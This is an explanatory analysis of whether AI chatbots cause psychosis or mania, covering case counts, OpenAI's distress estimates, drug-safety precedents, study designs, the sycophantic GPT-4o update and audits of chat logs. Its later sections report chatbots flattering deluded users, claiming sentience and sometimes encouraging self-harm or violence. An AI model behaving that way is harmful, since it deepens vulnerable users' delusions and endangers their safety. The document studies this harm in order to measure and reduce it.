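A small number of reports can't rule out an excess either. The 185 support-group accounts, the 36 cases in the news review, and the 38 Danish and 28 Vanderbilt patients add up to at most 287 separate cases. Many of these cases did not involve psychosis, and some did not involve ChatGPT. An extra 2,400 cases a year would be more than eight times that total.

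The support group received 102 accounts of delusions in about six months, during which more than 100,000 ChatGPT users would have become psychotic by coincidence. The ratio of reported to expected cases is about 0.001, which would imply, absurdly, that ChatGPT prevents nearly all psychosis. Vaccine manufacturers allowed for missing reports by assuming that people reported only 50% or 25% of cases, but assuming 25% here would raise the ratio to only 0.004. The real share reported is unknown but must be far below 25%.

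The total can also hide a large effect on a small group, as it did with myocarditis. The table shows what the same 2,400 extra cases would mean if they all occurred among ChatGPT's heaviest users.

| Group with all the extra cases | Users | Expected by coincidence | Increase in the group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 million | 239,400 | 1% |
| Heaviest 10% | 90 million | 23,940 | 10% |
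| Heaviest 1% | 9 million | 2,394 | Doubled |
| Heaviest 0.1% | 900,000 | 239 | 11 times as high |

A doubling among 9 million people would be much easier to detect than a 1% rise among 900 million. However, the table assumes that heavy users would otherwise have the average risk. Some people use a chatbot heavily because they are already becoming ill, so the expected number of cases among heavy users should be higher. Nobody has measured how much higher.

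### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The estimate of 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Signs in messages | Share of weekly users | Users, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
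| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental-health experts review its definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. It described the results as an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its methods and users changed, and warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low percentages. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added. The post gives no margin of error.

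OpenAI's February 2026 update contains a new user count but no new estimate of distress. Google had published no comparable figure for suicidal conversations with Gemini as of May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

These figures are based on what people wrote, so they don't show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions his delusions counts towards the 0.07%. A woman whom ChatGPT persuades to see a doctor might also count. Someone who becomes paranoid after months of conversation but never mentions it does not. A safer model could therefore prevent harm without changing the percentage.

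The weekly figure also can't be compared directly with the 240,000 new cases expected in a year. OpenAI found 560,000 users with possible signs in a week, while the expected number of new cases is about 4,600 a week. People with long-standing illness, people with mania and false alarms could account for most of the gap. The weekly figure can't simply be multiplied by 52 either, because the same people may show signs in more than one week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

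### False alarms when the condition is rare

Suppose 700 of every million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of other users unflagged (its specificity).

| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
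| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,629 users the detector flags, only 630 (39%) actually show signs. The detector wrongly flags only one in 1,000 unaffected users, but unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one. As a result, it flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the share who are affected.

The same detector would be almost useless for finding new illness. At the background rate, about 5 users in a million have a first psychotic episode in any week, and the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms among the rest. Checking each message separately would produce even more false alarms. If the detector had the same specificity for each message and its errors were independent, an unaffected user who sent 50 messages in a week would have about a 5% chance of triggering at least one.

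OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It does not say how many, or whether it corrected the 0.07% for them. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the detector's specificity must be at least 99.93%, since a less specific one would flag more people than that by mistake. At 99.93%, every flagged user could be a false alarm. At 99.95%, with 90% sensitivity, the true number of cases would be about 178,000 among 800 million users. Raising specificity by another 0.04 percentage points, to 99.99%, would triple that estimate to about 533,000.

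Clinicians could measure false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations, with privacy safeguards. Missed cases are harder to measure because, in the table, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain, on average, less than one of the 70 people the detector missed. Reviewers would do better to oversample users who came close to being flagged, then adjust for the oversampling when they calculate the rate.

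A separate OpenAI system, which alerts parents when teenagers discuss self-harm, may miss many cases. In tests described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the test, saying alerts can take hours to become active on newly linked accounts.

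### The denominators companies could publish

To calculate how many cases to expect by coincidence in any group of users, analysts need to know how many people are in the group. Companies could publish three kinds of count without revealing anyone's conversations.

| Count | Why analysts need it | A safe form |
|---|---|---|
| Active users by age band and country | The background rate varies about eightfold with age and even more between places | Monthly totals, rounded to the nearest thousand |
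| Hours of use | A risk confined to heavy users disappears in an average | Number of users in each band, such as under 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 20 and over 20 hours a week |
| Model version | A faulty update may last only days | Users and hours for each version, by day |

The counts would be most useful if they were broken down by age, hours of use and version together, because analysts might need to know how many people aged 18 to 24 used a particular version for more than 20 hours a week. Six age bands, four bands of hours and five versions make 120 groups, which would average 7.5 million people each for 900 million users. Companies could merge or withhold any group small enough to identify someone, as the Danish researchers did with categories of fewer than five patients.

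OpenAI already has some of this information. Its system estimates whether a user is under 18 and moves those it identifies as minors to a teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In October 2026, the company reported that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. Geo News' account of the figures omits the total number of teenagers, so readers cannot calculate how many used it for that long. For adults, OpenAI would need to use ages that users supply or survey a sample.

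The age bands should match those in health statistics. Serradell and colleagues describe vaccine data in which one source used five-year bands and another ten-year bands, so analysts had to estimate how many people fell into each group. The counts also need to continue as long as people are reporting harm. American authorities stopped updating their public figures on Covid-19 vaccinations in May 2023, but regulators kept asking for observed-to-expected analyses. Some manufacturers then ignored newer reports, while others estimated doses from distribution or insurance data.

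Even with perfect denominators, researchers could calculate only the expected number of cases. To count the observed cases, they would still need to know which people with a first psychotic episode had used the chatbot, for how long, and which version they had used.

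## Testing whether a signal reflects cause

If first episodes of psychosis were unusually common among a chatbot's heaviest users, the chatbot might have caused them, or people who were becoming ill might have used it more. Drug regulators have faced similar questions about psychiatric side effects, and in two well-known cases, trials led to opposite conclusions.

### Varenicline and antidepressants

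Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. In 2009 the FDA gave it the agency's strongest warning after reports of suicidal tendencies, hostility and depression (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). But people taking varenicline are giving up nicotine, and withdrawal alone can make them anxious, depressed or hostile. In 2014 the manufacturer, Pfizer, asked the FDA to drop the warning, citing pooled trials and observational studies. The agency's advisers voted to wait for a large trial that the FDA had already required (Pharmacy Times, *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*).

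That trial, EAGLES, recruited 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of them with a psychiatric disorder. Researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of varenicline, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Everyone received dummy versions of the other treatments, so neither participants nor staff knew who was taking which treatment. Trained interviewers asked every participant about the same symptoms. The main outcome combined 16 kinds of symptom, including delusions, mania and suicidal behaviour.

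Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the results using Bayes factors in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*. Their Bayes factors measure how well the data fit a harm of the size the trial was planned to detect, relative to no harm. A value below one third counts as evidence of no harm, and a value between one third and 3 is inconclusive. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

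| Participants | Varenicline minus placebo, in percentage points (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) | 0.07 |
| No psychiatric disorder | −1.1 (−2.3 to 0.1) | 0.08 |
| Psychiatric disorder | +1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6) | 0.52 |

Ten of 19 advisers then voted to remove the boxed warning, and the FDA did so in December 2016. Its notice, FDA (2016), describes the risk as lower than previously suspected but still present, especially in people with a mental illness. The trial is least informative about the most vulnerable patients because it admitted only people who were clinically stable and not at high risk of self-harm.

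The results also depended on how severe a symptom had to be to count. EAGLES found no significant increase in moderate or severe psychiatric events with bupropion. A later review, *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, counted events of any severity and concluded that bupropion increases them, although more than 95% of its data on these events came from EAGLES. Anyone testing a chatbot signal should therefore set the severity threshold before looking at the results.

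Trials confirmed the suspicion that antidepressants can cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people. In 1990, psychiatrists described six adults who became intensely suicidal after starting fluoxetine (Prozac). Depression was an obvious alternative explanation, and in 1991 the FDA's advisers found no credible evidence that the drug was the cause. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Some companies had recorded suicidal events under vague terms such as "emotional lability", so outside experts reclassified the events without knowing who had taken the drug. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

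Later pooled trials showed that the effect varied with age. For every 1,000 people treated, antidepressants led to 14 more cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among under-18s, five more at ages 18 to 24, one fewer at ages 25 to 64, and six fewer at 65 and over. An average across all ages could have hidden the harm to young people.

In both cases, reports raised a question worth testing, but they could not show whether the drug was the cause because the condition being treated could produce the same symptoms. Trials answered the question by comparing treated patients with placebo groups who had the same condition. Weight-loss drugs also had a suspected link to suicidal thoughts, but as in the varenicline case, pooled trials found no increase.

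### Designs that do not need a trial

A similar trial for chatbots and psychosis, run for a year, would need about 88,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the background rate, which is 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. Researchers would therefore start with observational designs.

| Design | What it compares | Bias it removes | Whether reverse causation survives |
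|---|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled case series | A patient's heavy-use weeks with the same patient's other weeks | Lasting differences between people, such as genes or childhood trauma | Yes |
| Case-crossover | A patient's use just before the illness with the same patient's earlier use | The same lasting differences | Yes |
| Case-control study with uniform questions | Past use by people with and without the illness | Unequal questioning | Yes, unless the questions cover a period well before the first symptoms |
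| Cohort with linked chat logs | Later illness in heavier and lighter users | Faulty memory and selective reporting | Partly |
| Before-and-after study of an update | Illness among a chatbot's users before, during and after the change | Differences in who chooses to use a chatbot heavily | No, if the analysis ignores how much each person used it |

A self-controlled case series includes only people who have had the illness and examines when it happened. Suppose 100 people went into hospital with psychosis during one year, and each had used a chatbot heavily for eight of the 52 weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 15 admissions would fall in those weeks. If 40 did, the weekly rate would be 3.7 times as high during heavy use as at other times. A family history of schizophrenia could not explain this difference, because each person had the same family history all year.

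However, reverse causation could explain the ratio. Fifteen people might have coincidentally gone into hospital during heavy use, while another 25 started using the chatbot heavily because early psychosis was keeping them awake. The ratio would then be nearly the same even if the chatbot were harmless. Analysts can check for this by dating the illness from its first symptoms instead of the admission. If many people's symptoms began in the fortnight before their heavy use, the illness probably led to the use. But the earliest changes, such as poor sleep, may come before anything a patient or relative recognises as a symptom.

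The method also assumes that falling ill does not change later exposure, which is false if the hospital takes away the patient's phone. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by using only data from before the illness. It might compare use in the week before the first symptoms with use in a week three months earlier. If 30 people used the chatbot heavily only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one, the odds ratio is 30 / 10 = 3. Growing use of chatbots would raise this ratio even if the chatbots were harmless. Researchers can correct for growth by making the same comparison in healthy people, but that does not remove reverse causation.

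A case-control study would ask people with a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without one, the same questions about chatbot use. This would avoid the selective questioning that affects the hospital-record studies. Asking about use six months before the first symptoms would reduce reverse causation, but it would miss harm that develops within weeks. People may also not remember their use that far back.

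Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their chat logs for linkage to health records, which would avoid the memory problem. A cohort study would measure sleep and any unusual beliefs in people who were well, then follow them to see whether heavy use came before or after changes in either. The cohort would need to be very large, because 100,000 average adults would have only about 27 first episodes a year, with fewer than three among the heaviest tenth of users if that group's risk were average. People who agree to share their logs may also differ from those who refuse.

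### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange and that affected people for reasons unrelated to their health. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 April 2025 is a good candidate, because its timing did not depend on whether any user was developing psychosis. Analysts keep this advantage only if they compare everyone who received the update with everyone who did not, regardless of hours of use. If they select the heaviest users during the update, they over-represent people who were using ChatGPT heavily because they were already ill.

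Users were exposed to the update at full strength for only about three days, and to a weaker form for another day or two after OpenAI's first fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did. The two groups can be compared, but their exposure differed by less than a day, and they probably also used ChatGPT differently.

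Researchers could count emergency visits and admissions for first-episode psychosis, mania and self-harm in the four weeks after the update. Suppose a group of hospitals served 10 million ChatGPT users. They would expect about 204 first episodes of psychosis in that time even if the update had no effect, and a rise of about 20% would be large enough to detect. If the update doubled the risk only among the heaviest 1% of users, it would add about two cases, too few to detect. The hospitals would need daily counts from several earlier years to allow for seasonal patterns, and OpenAI's records of which patients had used ChatGPT and which version each had received.

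OpenAI may hold data for a stronger test. Before launch, it tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which normally assigns people to the old or new version at random. These users had the new version before any news coverage. The company looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but it could still examine what they wrote after receiving the update. If each group had 100,000 people, about 70 per group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week at the 0.07% rate that OpenAI later estimated, so a doubling would be easy to detect. Each group would have only about two first episodes of psychosis in four weeks. The analysis should use only the users' own messages, because a more sycophantic chatbot would write more delusional text whether or not it affected its users.

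Emotional use of ChatGPT was already growing, so analysts would need an interrupted time series that allows for this trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would be much weaker. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using the chatbot for mental health support, and about becoming attached to it, began rising soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024.

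The effects of ChatGPT's memory across conversations, introduced the same month, are harder to separate from those of the update. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. The update might therefore have been most harmful to people who had memory switched on.

Withdrawing a chatbot's personality may also upset people, so the weeks after a rollback are not a clean baseline. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 changes to AI companions, including the April update, and studied Reddit posts around such changes. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief rose immediately afterwards. The study included most changes only if there was a documented negative reaction to them, so the average probably exaggerates the effect of a typical change. The posts also cannot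 confirm that anyone became ill.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 is a second natural experiment. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an immediate backlash, in which some users called the change the first "killing" of an AI model. A less flattering model might reduce delusions, but losing a companion might increase suicidal distress, so researchers would have to count the two outcomes separately.

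Comparing the April update with the version before it would show only whether a few days of extra sycophancy had a large and fairly quick effect. The earlier version was also GPT-4o, so finding no rise would not show that chatbots in general are harmless.

### Laboratory tests and real chat logs

Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot behaves in ways that could plausibly make someone worse. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Psychiatry* study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts that expressed psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as appropriate, partially appropriate or inappropriate. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high with psychotic prompts as with neutral ones for the free version,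 and about nine times as high for GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version.

An odds ratio of 43 is larger than the ratio between the two rates of bad replies. If 2% of replies to neutral prompts fell short, about 47% of replies to psychotic prompts would have, which is roughly 23 times the rate. Neutral prompts are also easier to answer well, so part of the gap reflects task difficulty. The study tested single replies, whereas most published cases developed over long conversations.

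*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten exchanges. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as seeking agreement or help with a risky plan. Each kind of user had three conversations with each chatbot, 810 in all. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

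Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and rose as conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health problem received less concerning replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok.

The researchers also tested cause and effect within the conversations by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the original, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, but it provides no evidence about illness because the users were simulated. They were also told to provoke failures, so the scores do not describe ordinary conversations. Clinicians agreed only moderately with the automated scores (a correlation of 0.49), though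 they agreed with one another slightly less (0.41).

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from the real chat logs of 19 users who had shown signs of delusions. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its agreement with human raters was moderate (kappa 0.57). In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

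The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. In the 69 messages where users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives both 17% and 33.3% for how often it encouraged violence.

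The study has no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter people who never become deluded just as often, particularly since the definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but a person already absorbed in a chatbot may both declare love and keep talking. Logs from similar users who stayed well would help separate these explanations.

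In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the same logs to newer models. Delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of replies from GPT-5.4. The difference overstates the improvement, because they had chosen those passages for their harmful replies. When they gave the same passages to GPT-4o again, the figure fell to 50.3% even though the model had not improved. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation still raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

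All these studies measure a hazard, meaning something capable of causing harm. The number of people harmed also depends on how often the situation arises and what the reply does to the person:

people harmed = people in the situation × chance of a bad reply × chance that the reply causes harm

Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot about a delusion and 40% get a bad reply. If one bad reply in 1,000 makes someone seriously worse, four people are harmed. If one in ten does, 400 are. Laboratory tests estimate only the share of bad replies, and only in situations that researchers choose. For example, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 severe real cases. A language model classified about 37% of the replies as making matters worse. That percentage describes scripted crises, and the model rated the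 replies without seeing the earlier conversation.

### Trials and longitudinal studies of users

No trial or longitudinal study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been large enough to test whether chatbots cause psychosis, mania or suicide attempts. Existing trials mostly concern milder outcomes. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. Only about 100 people used the chatbot, so even if none of them had become psychotic, the trial could not have ruled out a 3% risk of psychosis. Results from a therapy chatbot are also a poor guide to the effects of general-purpose chatbots.

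Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in an experiment that Do and colleagues cite. Heavier users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. At the background rate, a group that size would have about 0.02 first episodes of psychosis in four weeks. The study could therefore detect changes that might come before a severe illness, but it provides almost no evidence about the illness itself.

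### What researchers could randomise

Researchers cannot ethically assign people with delusions to a chatbot that affirms their beliefs, but they can test a proposed safeguard against the current product. For example, they could randomly give some users a model that challenges implausible beliefs or suggests a break late at night. If a company is unsure whether a safeguard helps, or cannot introduce it everywhere at once, it could choose at random who gets it first. Delaying a fix it already knows works would be much harder to justify.

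Smaller experiments could test the steps that might lead to illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised studies that compare different levels of sycophancy or different ways of ending a conversation. After each conversation, volunteers would report how certain they felt, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they wanted to continue, and researchers would also track their sleep. Such studies would need rules for stopping early and would have to screen out people at high risk. Like EAGLES, they would therefore reveal least about the people most likely to be harmed.

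Only chatbot companies have enough users for a trial that measures severe outcomes. They already run A/B tests, but people who accept a product's terms have not knowingly agreed to a study of psychosis. An independent ethics board should approve any such trial, and an outside committee should be able to stop it.

### Querying chat logs without pooling them

The FDA's Sentinel System suggests how outsiders could study private records without collecting them in one place. Insurers and health systems keep their own data and convert it to a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program. They run it on their own computers and return summary results, which the FDA combines.

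A chatbot regulator could do the same with OpenAI, Google and smaller companies. Its program might count active users by week, age band and model version, and how many in each group sent messages that showed signs of delusions. No conversation would have to leave the company. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an hour of use or a new version. Human reviewers would also have to check the program on a sample from each company, because a detector that works on ChatGPT conversations might misclassify role-play on a companion app.

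This arrangement would be enough to study changes in what users write, such as a jump in delusional messages after an update, but not hospital admissions. Sentinel's partners typically hold both a patient's prescriptions and diagnoses, whereas chatbot companies have the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses. To link these records for people who consent, the company and the hospital could each convert the same identifying details into a coded token. An independent body could match the tokens and release only totals, withholding any small enough to identify someone.

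Chatbot companies also have a conflict of interest that Sentinel's partners mostly do not. OpenAI would be searching for harm from its own product while facing lawsuits over it, whereas an insurer that runs the FDA's program did not make the drug. Independent auditors would therefore need to confirm that each company ran the program unchanged on complete logs. They could test this by planting invented conversations and checking that the program counted them.
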